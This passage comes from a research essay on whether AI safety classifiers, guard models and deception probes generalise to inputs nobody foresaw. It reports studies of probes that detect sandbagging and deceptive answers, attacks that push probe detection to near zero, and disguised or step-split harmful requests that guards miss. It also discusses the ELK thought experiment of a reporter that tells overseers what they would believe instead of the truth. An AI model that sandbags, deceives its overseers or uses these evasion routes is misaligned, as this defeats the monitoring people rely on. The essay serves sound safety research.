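Kumar also tested probes trained on one kind of deception on another kind. A probe trained on role-played deception and tested on answers that contradict the model's own beliefs had an AUROC of 0.854 at 4 billion parameters but 0.222 at 27 billion, so the larger model's probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than deceptive ones. Kumar infers that larger models represent different kinds of deception further apart. If that is right, the model may have no single concept that covers everything people call deception, and the gap between c and h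 is large. But a probe that had learned the quirks of role-play instead of deception would fail in the same way.

### Finding the directions that transfer

Another experiment suggests that the probe may be at fault. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained probes on role-played deception in Llama 3.1 8B. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.706 on false reports about insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Yoo and Skapars then broke the activations down into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training examples varied most. Probes trained on the target examples within those components reached between 0.869 and 0.950, so the components contained the information needed to classify those examples more accurately.

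A probe trained on the target data might have learned that dataset's quirks, so Yoo and Skapars also ran a stricter test. They trained the probe's weights only on the role-play examples and used the target examples only to choose which components the probe could use. On average, between 8 and 15 components were enough to reach 0.929 on the insider-trading reports and 0.832 on sandbagging. A probe trained on role-play data can therefore detect other deception, provided it is kept from using the wrong directions. The components that the original probe weighted most heavily transferred no better than the full activations.

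Developers have no examples of a kind of deception they did not foresee, so Yoo and Skapars had a language model read the texts that scored highest and lowest on each component, describe the contrast and judge whether it would hold elsewhere. Using the 19 components it rated best helped the probe find a more general contrast, raising the AUROC to 0.881 on the insider-trading reports and closing 78% of the gap to the guided search. This helped much less on sandbagging, the least familiar kind of deception, where the AUROC rose only to 0.662, closing 25% of the gap.

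Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, chose the directions for their probes before looking at any labelled dataset. They had Llama 3.2 3B play honest characters, such as a whistleblower and a fact-checker, and deceptive ones, such as a spin doctor. They recorded the average activations for each character and found the three directions along which the characters differed most. Probes restricted to these directions generalised better than ordinary probes for most pairs of training and test datasets, though some did worse on the dataset they had trained on. That trade is usually a good one for a safety classifier, because errors on familiar text are easier to discover. An 8-billion-parameter model gave broadly similar results.

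For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the datasets fell into two clusters, and ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them. The persona directions narrowed this gap in transfer. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether the clusters reflect two concepts in the model or how the researchers chose the characters.

### Changing where and how the probe reads

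Some remedies change the text the model reads rather than the training examples. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify the message as malicious or benign. They trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the instruction and always tested it on a dataset it had not trained on. The average AUROC rose by 0.038 for a Llama model and 0.032 for a Gemma model, but by only 0.006 for a Qwen model whose score was already near the maximum.

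For Llama and Gemma, asking the model to sort messages into classes called A and B, with no explanation, worked about as well as calling the classes "malicious" and "benign". The benefit seems to come from asking for a classification at all, rather than from the words bringing out the model's concept of malice. David and Fomin explicitly don't claim that their probe reads real harmfulness. Naming the real classes did help at very low false-alarm rates.

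Where a probe reads a model's activations can matter more than how varied its training data is. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), ordinary typos disrupted probes even though the models still largely interpreted users' requests correctly, so the probes' errors mostly come from the gap between f and c. Training on text with typos left the probe 3.7 percentage points below its performance on clean text, while reading the activations after an added instruction, away from the misspelt word, left it only 0.6 points below.

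The table compares the measured gains in AUROC on unfamiliar data.

| Remedy | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Varied styles, same layer (Kumar) | Unseen styles, 27B model | 0.062 |
| Components chosen by description (Yoo and Skapars) | Insider-trading reports | 0.175 |
| Components chosen by description (Yoo and Skapars) | Sandbagging | 0.056 |
| Request to classify (David and Fomin) | Unseen harmful datasets, Llama | 0.038 |

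We can't rank the remedies by their gains, because a probe that starts at 0.921 has far less room to improve than one that starts at 0.706. No one has tried all the remedies on the same model and test.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that probes built on sparse autoencoder features did worse than ordinary linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar requests. Such features had seemed a more principled remedy because a probe could use one for harm and ignore the one for questions. The models may still have held the concept, since the ordinary probes worked on the same activations. The autoencoder may have discarded useful information or split harm into several features that didn't transfer. David and Fomin also cite earlier work by Fomin in which malicious-input classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on unseen datasets. That work found that autoencoder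 features specific to each dataset did not cause the loss, so deleting them would not be enough to repair a probe.

### Failures that could belong to either gap

When a probe fails on a long conversation, it can be hard to tell whether the fault lies with the probe or the model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that activation probes perform poorly on long texts and many-turn conversations, and that language models themselves have difficulty with both. If a probe misses a threat buried in a hundred pages, the model may have failed to keep track of it, or the probe may have read the wrong position. Asking the model about the threat directly would help to distinguish these cases, much as it did for HarmBench.

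Deliberate attacks are harder to diagnose this way. Kumar cites experiments in which adding a string of text cut a probe's detection rate to nearly zero. If the model then carries out the harmful request, it has evidently understood what the user wanted, but it may no longer represent the request as harmful. Asking the model for a verdict adds text to the input, which could restore a judgement that was absent when the probe ran.

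## Do larger classifiers cover inputs nobody foresaw?

Redwood never tested its guess that much bigger models would learn more from each adversarial example. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) came close in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, where they attacked classifiers whose sizes differed by a factor of more than a thousand, though on tasks much simpler than recognising injury.

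### Size without practice against attacks

Howe and colleagues built classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters from Pythia, a research family of language models, and classifiers with 0.5 to 14 billion from Qwen2.5, a newer and more capable family. They trained each classifier on 20,000 labelled examples of one task. Two were everyday tasks, recognising spam and telling whether a film review was positive. Two used people's comparisons of chatbot answers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness. The last two, which they tested only on the Pythia models, had exact rules: whether two passwords matched, and whether the first word of a text was longer than the second.

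An automated attack then added text to each input to try to change the classifier's verdict. It left the original words alone, so the right answer should have stayed the same. Howe and colleagues checked this by hand on a sample wherever the task's design didn't guarantee it. Redwood couldn't assume the right answer would stay the same, but its test was broader because its attackers could rewrite the text itself.

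The main measure was

attack success = (inputs right before the attack and wrong after it) / (inputs right before the attack).

If a classifier already misjudged an input, that input doesn't count, so the measure mostly leaves out mistakes that come from ignorance.

Size alone did not reliably protect classifiers from attack. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia classifier almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. But on spam, a classifier with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference on word length. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed harder to fool on reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam.

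An ordinary test would not have revealed any of this. Before the attack, the smallest Pythia classifier was 98% accurate on the spam task, and the largest was 99% accurate.

In the word-length task, the largest classifier learned a rule that was 96% accurate on normal inputs but failed when an attacker added text. This task is especially informative because nobody disputes which of two words is longer, so a vague human category can't explain the failure. An alien concept of length can't explain it either, given the classifier's accuracy on normal inputs.

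### Learning from attacks

Howe and colleagues next tried adversarial training, which adds successful attacks to the training data with their correct labels. In each round, they attacked the current classifier, added 200 attacked examples to a pool, and trained on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and normal data. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. With enough rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size.

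Redwood's guess about larger models was right here. They needed fewer rounds, and so fewer adversarial examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more computing power in total, because each round requires more for a large model.

The two findings are compatible. Training on ordinary examples doesn't penalise a cue that works on normal text but that an attacker can change, so a large model can rely on it as much as a small one. Adversarial training does penalise the cue. A larger model has probably already learned better cues, so it needs fewer adversarial examples to switch to one. In terms of the error inequality, increasing the model's size may improve the concept c, while adversarial training moves the classifier f towards c.

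Another result from Howe and colleagues fits this explanation. When they tested whole chatbots, which must refuse harmful requests, the larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently harder to attack. These models had already received safety training, and the researchers think the larger ones had learned more from it.

But the classifiers may have learned something much less useful than the human category. If every attack adds odd text in the same place, a classifier can resist the attacks by ignoring odd text there. Howe and colleagues tested for this by changing the attack.

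- After training on a strong attack, classifiers of every size resisted a weaker one. The amount of protection carried over did not depend on size.
- After training on a weak attack, small classifiers gained some protection against a strong one, whose success fell from above 95% to below 75%. Large classifiers gained less.
- When the added text moved a little way from its usual position, large classifiers kept most of their protection and small ones lost more of theirs.
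- When it moved to the far end of the input, no classifier was reliably protected, whatever its size. Howe and colleagues ran this test only once because it was expensive.

A classifier that relied only on the email's meaning would give the same answer wherever the extra text was placed. The larger models therefore learned a broader defence, but it was still partly specific to the attack used in training. How well it works against an attack nobody foresaw depends largely on how different that attack is from the ones in training, which is hard to know beforehand.

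Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' costs. Let D be the computing power spent on adversarial training, and A the power an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of fixed size, their trend lines have the form

A = k · Dˢ, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, doubling the defender's spending would raise the attacker's cost by only 41%, so the attacker would gain if both sides doubled their spending. Larger models had higher lines, though, so a large enough model might cost more to attack than to defend. That is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

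### Guard models outside the benchmarks

Guard models from large companies have far more safety training than these classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten of them on 1,445 prompts. Most of the prompts came from public collections, but 145 were new, and many of those presented a harmful aim as business or research. Every guard was less accurate on the new prompts. The accuracy of the best one overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

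These accuracies are not quite comparable, because 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with about 62% of the public ones. A guard that rarely flags anything will therefore be less accurate on the new prompts, even if it detects harm equally well in both sets.

We can roughly correct for this using Young's totals. Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so its decline is real. (The figures for new prompts are ranges because the totals don't include separate results for the ten harmless ones.) LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but it was about equally bad at catching harmful prompts in both sets, catching 21–22% of the public ones and 19–27% of the new ones.

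Young also reports that smaller versions of two guards beat larger ones. Here, too, overall accuracy can mislead. A guard that flagged every prompt would have scored 65%, more than seven of the ten guards did. It helps to separate how well a guard distinguishes harmful prompts from how readily it flags anything. A standard measure from the psychology of perception does this:

d′ = z(share of harmful prompts flagged) − z(share of harmless prompts flagged)

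Here z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of 0 means the guard doesn't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If its scores for the two kinds follow bell curves of equal width, changing the guard's threshold doesn't change d′. The table adds d′ to Young's figures.

| Guard | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts allowed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
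| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 57.6% | 64.1% | 0.55 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 21.8% | 97.3% | 1.15 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 44.9% | 94.3% | 1.45 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 32.2% | 95.9% | 1.28 |

The larger LlamaGuard seems to distinguish harmful prompts better than the smaller one, but it had lower accuracy because it flagged so little. The larger ShieldGemma was slightly worse than the smaller on this measure, though it got three more of the new prompts right. These results therefore provide little evidence that size itself makes guards worse.

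These values of d′ are rough because they treat every wrong answer as the opposite verdict, and some outputs were not verdicts. Two other guards answered the request instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. One of them, Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, had the smallest drop in accuracy on the new prompts.

The labels on the new prompts are also debatable, although Young's annotators agreed closely about them (κ = 0.89). In one prompt, somebody who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a vendor database. Whether the question is harmful depends on who is asking, and a moderator who can't tell that from the text might reasonably allow it.

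### Three sizes, one score

Guards also face a newer kind of input, instructions to AI agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,653 tasks that split a harmful aim into steps that each look legitimate. Given the full list of steps, the Qwen3Guard models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters flagged 16.59%, 15.30% and 16.21% of the tasks, respectively. Each figure has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so these differences could easily be chance. LlamaGuard-3-8B flagged 27.03%.

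The Qwen guards flagged between 0.87% and 2.30% when given only the first step. This is hardly a failure, since most people would allow the first step too. The results for the full list are more worrying, because the guards were given the whole plan.

Feng and colleagues suggest that training data, not capacity, limits these guards. This is plausible, since all three sizes presumably learned from similar examples, few of which would have looked like these tasks. But every task in the test was harmful, so the test couldn't measure false alarms. The 8-billion-parameter version might still be the better classifier if it flags far fewer harmless tasks than the smallest one while catching the same share of harmful ones.

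*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) found a similar pattern in a broader comparison of 33 systems from 17 developers. These included guard models and general models given a simple instruction to moderate, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Within a family, the more capable model did not reliably detect more misuse, but newer or larger models raised fewer false alarms. A study that reports only detection would miss this benefit.

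### Training data, threshold or concept?

The LlamaGuard results show how much the threshold matters, but the threshold can't explain Qwen3Guard-8B's decline. At the same threshold, its detection rate was 90% on public prompts and about a third of that on new ones. The most likely cause is its training data. Young says the guard may have trained on some of the public prompts, but that this can't be proved. Even if it didn't, it may have learned to recognise blatant wording, and the public prompts are mostly blatant while the new ones are disguised.

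This leaves open whether the general models that developers turned into guards have the right concept. Neither Young nor Feng and colleagues asked those models directly about the same prompts, so the best evidence comes from other comparisons.

Waibl and colleagues found that the best guards and the best general models did equally well on plain harmful requests, catching 93–96%, and that the guards were about five times faster. On disguised requests, general models had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets, and fewer false alarms. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, an earlier study in the same project, found in 2025 that general models beat commercial guards across a wide range of misuse. Guards have since caught up on plain requests, for which they have many training examples, but not on most disguised ones.

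This pattern suggests that capable general models have an understanding of harm that many guards either lack or don't use. We can't tell which from this comparison, because the general models are also much larger and have had much more training of every kind.

Small classifiers do surprisingly well on familiar inputs. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with 0.3 billion parameters, about the size of Redwood's. On established benchmarks of harmful requests, it averaged an F1 score of 87.7, compared with 89.4 for the best classifier tested, which has 7 billion parameters, and 69.6 for one with 27 billion. These results, which are the developers' own, are evidence that a small model can recognise well-known harms, but not that it can recognise new ones.

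In a small experiment, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026, *When Safety Geometry Collapses*) further trained three guards on 2,000 harmless instructions, much as a company might adapt a guard to its own business. WildGuard's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 35% to 5%, yet its activations still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones as well as before. The information about harm seems to have survived the training, but the output no longer reflected it.

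Granite Guardian fared worse. Its refusal rate fell from 85% to 0%, and the separation in its activations disappeared. Its outputs also became incoherent, so the training probably damaged the model in general. Both rates come from only 20 harmful prompts, with refusals identified by a simple keyword search.

Thresholds explain some of the strange effects of size, and narrow training data explains the large drops better than an alien concept of harm does. But none of these tests rules out that a model could have a human concept of blatant harm and a poor one of disguised harm.

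### Pictures that people misjudge too

Image models provide an older example of robustness improving with scale. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues studied how resistance to attack on CIFAR-10 depends on model size, the amount and quality of training data, and computing power. With the best combination, their network classified 73.71% of attacked pictures correctly, about three points better than the previous record.

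They also predicted from their curves that accuracy would level off below 100%. More scale would help, but some attacked pictures would apparently never get the right label. To find out why, they showed people the pictures that their best network had misclassified, and people got many of them wrong too.

The attacks in this test could change each picture only by a limited amount, but for these pictures that was enough to affect what people saw, which researchers had assumed wouldn't happen. If an attack turns a blurry cat into something that people take for a frog, a network that answers "frog" agrees with people but is still marked wrong, even though the picture doesn't meet the usual definition of an adversarial example.

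Even if people's concept of a cat is clear in such a case, their verdicts on particular pictures are not. This limits any test that treats one label as the truth, because a network's measured errors include both real mistakes and pictures with no clear answer. As the network improves, the unclear pictures make up a larger share of those errors. The study doesn't suggest that networks have reached human level. Bartoldson and colleagues argue for attacks that take account of whether people can still recognise the image, because invalid pictures distort the score.

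Howe and colleagues later cited this study among the evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem for images. They addressed the same difficulty in text by checking that an attack had not changed the right answer. Waibl and colleagues dealt with it by leaving borderline requests out of their moderation test, which makes the scores easier to trust, but the scores don't measure how classifiers handle those requests.

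People can also deliberately move the boundary of a safety category by changing the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses pairs of tests that show a guard the same picture under two written policies, one that allows it and one that forbids it. The guard scores only if it gets both tests right. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets about half of the individual tests right but scores zero on the pairs.

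### How to give a classifier its category

Developers can specify a classifier's category with labelled examples, with synthetic examples that a model generates from written rules, or with a written policy that the classifier reads for every decision. These methods rely on the model's own concepts in different ways.

A classifier trained on people's labels depends least on understanding the category's name. Redwood's classifier could learn the zombie rule from examples of zombies without understanding the word "injury", even if the rule didn't match the model's existing concepts. But when several rules fit the examples equally well, how the classifier treats inputs unlike those examples depends on which features are easiest for the model to use.

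Anthropic trains its constitutional classifiers on synthetic examples. It writes a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language, and has a language model generate examples that follow or break those rules. This provides examples of harms that no user has yet attempted, in as many styles as the developers think to request.

The generating model has to interpret the rules, so its concept matters more than the classifier's. If g is the verdict that the generating model would give, the error inequality becomes

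P(f ≠ h) ≤ P(f ≠ g) + P(g ≠ h).

More synthetic examples can shrink the first term, at least for the kinds of text the model generates, but they can't shrink the second. If the generating model classifies withholding medicine as non-violent, it will produce thousands of mislabelled examples.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that its classifiers withstood varied attacks in automated tests, including strategies absent from their training. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 real conversations by only 0.38%, with far fewer false alarms than Redwood's filter, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Researchers already know about the attacks they hold back from training, so withstanding those attacks is only indirect evidence that the classifiers would withstand ones nobody has imagined.

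Anthropic has since used the protected model's own activations as well. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports on a linear probe trained on Claude Sonnet 4's activations, with labels from a larger constitutional classifier. The probe was nearly as robust as separate classifiers, including one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, and combining a probe with a separate classifier was more robust and used less compute. All the systems were set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, so differences in caution can't explain the results. The probe did not improve when trained on more than about a quarter of the data.

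Probes trained on narrow datasets often fail on new ones, so this probe may work because its synthetic examples are varied. This experiment alone doesn't isolate the effect of that variety, because the probe also used every layer of a large model.

A guard that reads a policy relies on its own concepts more than other guards do. If the policy forbids "degrading" content and gives no examples, the model has to apply the rule using its own understanding of the word. This method has an obvious advantage when a company adds a rule that no training example covers, but it is less clear that such guards apply the rules they read.

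Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested this in *LPG* by taking texts that broke a rule in a policy, deleting only that rule, and checking whether the guard now called the text safe. Qwen3-4B, an ordinary model, called the text safe in 64% of cases when it answered directly and 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, which its developers trained specially to apply written policies, did so in only 36%.

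DynaGuard evidently kept flagging many texts that no remaining rule forbade. It seems to have applied a general, perhaps quite human, idea of what is unacceptable instead of the policy it was given. Reordering the rules also lowered its accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning model's accuracy hardly changed.

Li and colleagues conclude that special training had eroded the ability to reason about policies. They may be right, but their test compares models of different sizes. The 64% is also hard to interpret, because Qwen3-4B detected few violations even with the complete policy. The evidence that reasoning helps is more convincing, since the benefit appears within the same model. It also fits with GPT-3 recognising a death that Redwood's classifier had missed only when it went through the text step by step.

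Reasoning takes time and a guard has to check every message, so Li and colleagues trained their own guard to compress its reasoning into ten internal steps that it doesn't write out. It ran about eleven times faster than the reasoning model. They avoided showing it the same list of rules twice during training so that it couldn't just memorise the list.

Policy-reading guards can still be much better on some rules than on others. The 4-billion-parameter guard in *AdaGuard* (2026) was 89.30% accurate on one collection of user-written policies and 71.82% on another, DynaBench. Using a bigger model doesn't seem to be the quickest way to close such gaps. In *UniGuard* (2026), guards with 4 and 8 billion parameters were only slightly better on unfamiliar formats than one with 0.6 billion, and the 8-billion guard did not consistently beat the 4-billion one. *UniGuard* attributes most of its guards'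 improvement over ordinary guards to the structure of their training.

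## Do concepts change once a model surpasses people?

People could check nearly every verdict required of the classifiers described so far. Checking gets harder when a model outperforms its labellers, for instance at predicting which combinations of medicines will damage the liver. Such a model may represent the world with concepts that its labellers lack, and the category they want a classifier to apply may look quite different when expressed in those concepts.

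### Refined, added and replaced concepts

A model's ontology can change in three ways as it learns more. It may refine a concept, for example by dividing bruises according to which blood vessels burst, while everything people call a bruise remains a bruise. It may add a concept, such as a pattern of enzymes that predicts liver failure, and keep the old ones. Or it may replace a concept, so that nothing in the new ontology clearly corresponds to the old concept.

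When an agent replaces a concept that its goal refers to, it faces what *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls an ontological crisis. In one example, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything.

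De Blanc's remedy is to translate from the new ontology back to the old. Let U be the goal, which gives a value to each state in the old ontology, and let φ be a map that assigns each new state to an old one, or to a mixture of old ones. The translated goal is then

U_new(s) = U(φ(s)).

A computer searches for φ and a map in the other direction, so that each ontology reproduces the other's predictions as accurately as possible.

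In the test case, an agent believes that a corridor has four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that there are five. The search matched the old ends with the new ends and split the new middle place almost evenly between the two old middle places, so the agent should still go to the right-hand end.

A different goal would have translated less cleanly. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left, the same φ would give the new second place a value of 1 and the new middle place a value of about 0.5. Nothing about the corridor determines whether the middle place counts. A translated concept can be clear in typical cases but leave borderline ones undecided. Redwood's labellers had a similar problem with zombies and needed a ruling.

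De Blanc called the method ad hoc, and it is too slow for large ontologies. It also requires both ontologies to be written out, which nobody can do for a large language model.

### Injury in a finer vocabulary

Suppose a model describes bodies by their cells and sorts damage into 1,000 kinds. Redwood's labellers counted damage as an injury if it was at least as bad as a bruise or a cut. We can compute their category from the model's kinds only if each kind falls wholly inside it or wholly outside it.

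Refinement loses no information, but it can make a human category much harder to learn. If the model ranks the 1,000 kinds by severity and people apply a single cutoff to that ranking, there are 1,001 possible cutoffs, so the rule takes about 10 bits to write down. If people's verdicts follow no order that the model represents, the rule is a list of 1,000 separate answers and takes 1,000 bits. By the earlier formula, with the same settings, about 11,500 labelled examples are enough to learn the cutoff and about 700,000 are enough to learn the list.

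Replacement does lose information. Imagine a vocabulary without people or machines, only complex systems that break. One of its states, "serious damage to a complex system", covers 5% of passages. People call 60% of those passages injuries, and the rest describe wrecked robots. A classifier limited to this vocabulary must treat all the passages in a state alike, so its error rate can't fall below

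Σ P(s) · min[P(h = 1 | s), P(h = 0 | s)],

where the sum runs over all states s and h is the human category. This state alone contributes 0.05 × 0.4, or 2% of all passages, however many labels the developers collect. The model would have to recover the difference between a person and a robot. A model that predicts human writing can hardly do without that difference, so complete replacement seems unlikely for injury.

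An added concept doesn't raise this minimum, because the old terms are still available. But a classifier may learn the new concept by mistake if it coincides with the old one in the training data. People may also change their own category. Once a test can reveal liver damage that causes no symptoms, moderators might decide it counts as an injury.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the labeller

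A model can contain the information a classifier needs without reporting it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show. If a thief is going to tamper with the camera, the predictor must represent the tampering in some form to forecast the picture. The developers train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can label only the cases they understand, and two very different reporters fit those labels equally well.

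- The direct translator computes the human concept from the predictor's own variables. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it lies inside the vault.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer.

The two give different answers only when people would be fooled. If the labellers make some mistakes in training, the human simulator even fits the labels better, because it reproduces those mistakes.

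Safety classifiers have the same ambiguity. Labellers shown a recipe containing an obscure poison will probably mark it safe. A classifier that is a direct translator will flag the recipe if the underlying model represents the ingredient as poisonous, while a human simulator will pass it. Developers therefore have to decide whether h means the verdict people give or the verdict they would give if they had the model's information.

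Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would make training favour the direct translator. Penalising complexity might favour the translator at first, but would favour the simulator once the predictor is large enough. The translator needs only a formula for each concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, and the formulas can keep growing as the predictor's ontology moves further from ours. They also considered comparing the reporter's answers across similar scenes. A simulator would report tampering where it is obvious and report none in an almost identical scene where it is hidden, which should look suspicious. However, a more sophisticated bad reporter could keep its answers consistent.

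These counterexamples show what could happen in the worst case, not how often it would happen. The Alignment Research Center, which published the report, said in its announcement that the core difficulty is mapping an AI's model of the world to a human's. Yet Christiano and colleagues thought an AI was unlikely to simply model atoms instead of everyday objects. They worried more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's computation don't correspond to anything people would recognise as an abstraction. They thought language models might already work partly this way, but might also turn out to use mostly human concepts.

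### Chess concepts that grandmasters could learn

Games allow a more direct test, because machines have already surpassed people at them. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, with no human games to copy and no reward for humanlike play. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) nevertheless found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the model's activations, which is good evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis.

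Many of these concepts became predictable during the same stage of training in which AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly. The network had received the position of the pieces from the start, so it must have begun to compute something new. This is evidence that the probes weren't simply computing the concepts from the position, which already determines many of them. The probes still don't prove that AlphaZero used the concepts to choose its moves.

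*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. The researchers first found features in AlphaZero's games that were absent from human games. They then searched its representations for concepts without human labels, and used its training history to select complex positions. Four of the world's best grandmasters improved after studying positions that illustrated the concepts.

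These concepts were therefore unfamiliar to people but learnable. It is less clear whether people without a grandmaster's years of preparation, such as moderators, could learn such concepts readily. With only four players, it is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from practice. The search found only some of AlphaZero's concepts, and any that can't be conveyed by examples would have been hard to demonstrate this way.

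Greater skill may not be the only reason for the differences. The researchers point out that AlphaZero and people also have different aims. AlphaZero learns to evaluate a position assuming that both sides will play perfectly, while a person has to consider what a fallible opponent will probably do. A weaker program with AlphaZero's aim might have some of the same unfamiliar concepts.

Both studies fit refinement and addition better than replacement. AlphaZero's activations contained many of the old concepts, and the new ones existed beside them.

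### Superhuman Go programs with a simple weakness

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them, and connected stones survive or are captured as a group. The rules define capture exactly, so a vague human category can't explain a program's mistakes about which groups are safe.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its strategy exploits groups of stones that form a loop. The program could win even when KataGo used up to ten million steps of search for each move, so more search was not a reliable defence. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy and won convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

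KataGo evidently judged safety well in almost every position that arises in ordinary play, or it could not have been so strong. Its judgement failed on loops, which presumably seldom matter when strong programs play each other. A person who understood the loop could exploit the mistake, so the human concept was better on these positions, and we needn't call KataGo's concept alien. Olah's curve is based on the assumption that concepts stay crisp but become stranger above human level, which doesn't fit this case because KataGo's concept of safety was familiar and had not become crisp.

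*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences: training programs on hand-constructed positions, training them repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the network. Some worked against known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the loop strategy.

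The programs had apparently learned to handle particular loops without learning what the loops had in common. Similarly, the protection that Howe and colleagues' classifiers gained depended partly on where an attacker put the added text. Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favourable case for defenders because the programs play extraordinarily well on average and the game is a contest by nature. A safety classifier has to handle a much wider range of inputs.

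### How far do the lessons of games extend?

The chess results give some reason for optimism about language models. If human concepts appear in a program trained without human games, they should be at least as likely to appear in a model trained on human writing.

The new chess concepts are a weaker guide to what will happen to a concept like violence. The rules of chess decide who won, so a chess program benefits from abandoning human concepts whenever this wins more games. A violence classifier has no such independent score, because people's judgments define its correct answers. It can be more consistent than a tired moderator, but if everyone calls stabbing violent and the classifier doesn't, the classifier is wrong.

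Categories that depend on facts are different. Whether a recipe is poisonous doesn't depend on what labellers think, so a model can be right when all of them are wrong. Developers also build classifiers on models that have had other training, some of which now resembles a game.

### Odd words in written reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program rewards the model for a correct final answer, whatever the reasoning looks like. After such training, some models write very strangely. For example, the discussion under the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes the phrase "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3. Such writing might seem to show that the model is developing concepts alien to people.

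Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as the average divergence between human language and what the model writes:

drift = E[D_KL(P(reasoning, answer | x) ‖ π(reasoning, answer | x))]

Here x is a prompt, P describes what people would write, π describes what the model writes, and D_KL grows as the model gives less probability to what people write. They prove that training on worked solutions keeps drift below a finite limit. Rewarding only the answer sets no such limit, because the reasoning can change without affecting the reward. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can achieve.

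The last theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because its definition of drift counts answers as well as reasoning. Suppose people who write a certain piece of reasoning make a slip in the final answer 10% of the time. A model that writes identical reasoning but makes the same slips only once in a thousand times has a drift of about 0.37. At one slip in a million, its drift is about 1.06, and it keeps rising as the slips become rarer, even though all the reasoning is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They still count it as a change in language, because right answers after wrong reasoning would imply that the words had changed their meaning. That argument doesn't apply to a model that only makes fewer slips after the same reasoning.

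Sullivan and Koller also trained three small models on school mathematics, either on worked solutions or by reward, with five runs for each method. To measure how legible the reasoning was, they cut it off at ten points and had other models guess the final answer from what was left, without seeing the question. Training by reward made the Llama and Gemma models' reasoning harder to follow than training on worked solutions did. It made almost no difference for Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour.

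But the Llama and Gemma models solved only 23% and 12% of the problems after reward training, and muddled reasoning is hard to follow. To allow for this, Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy, but the versions trained on worked solutions had also been shown how to write clearly. In one example, the rewarded Llama model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it, which looks more like an error than a new concept.

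Separate Llama and Gemma runs trained with rewards also had more trouble following each other than runs trained on worked solutions did. If the odd language expressed better concepts that fit the world more closely, we might have expected the runs to become more alike. The runs could have learned the same concepts and used different words for them, but then the words would be a poor guide to the concepts.

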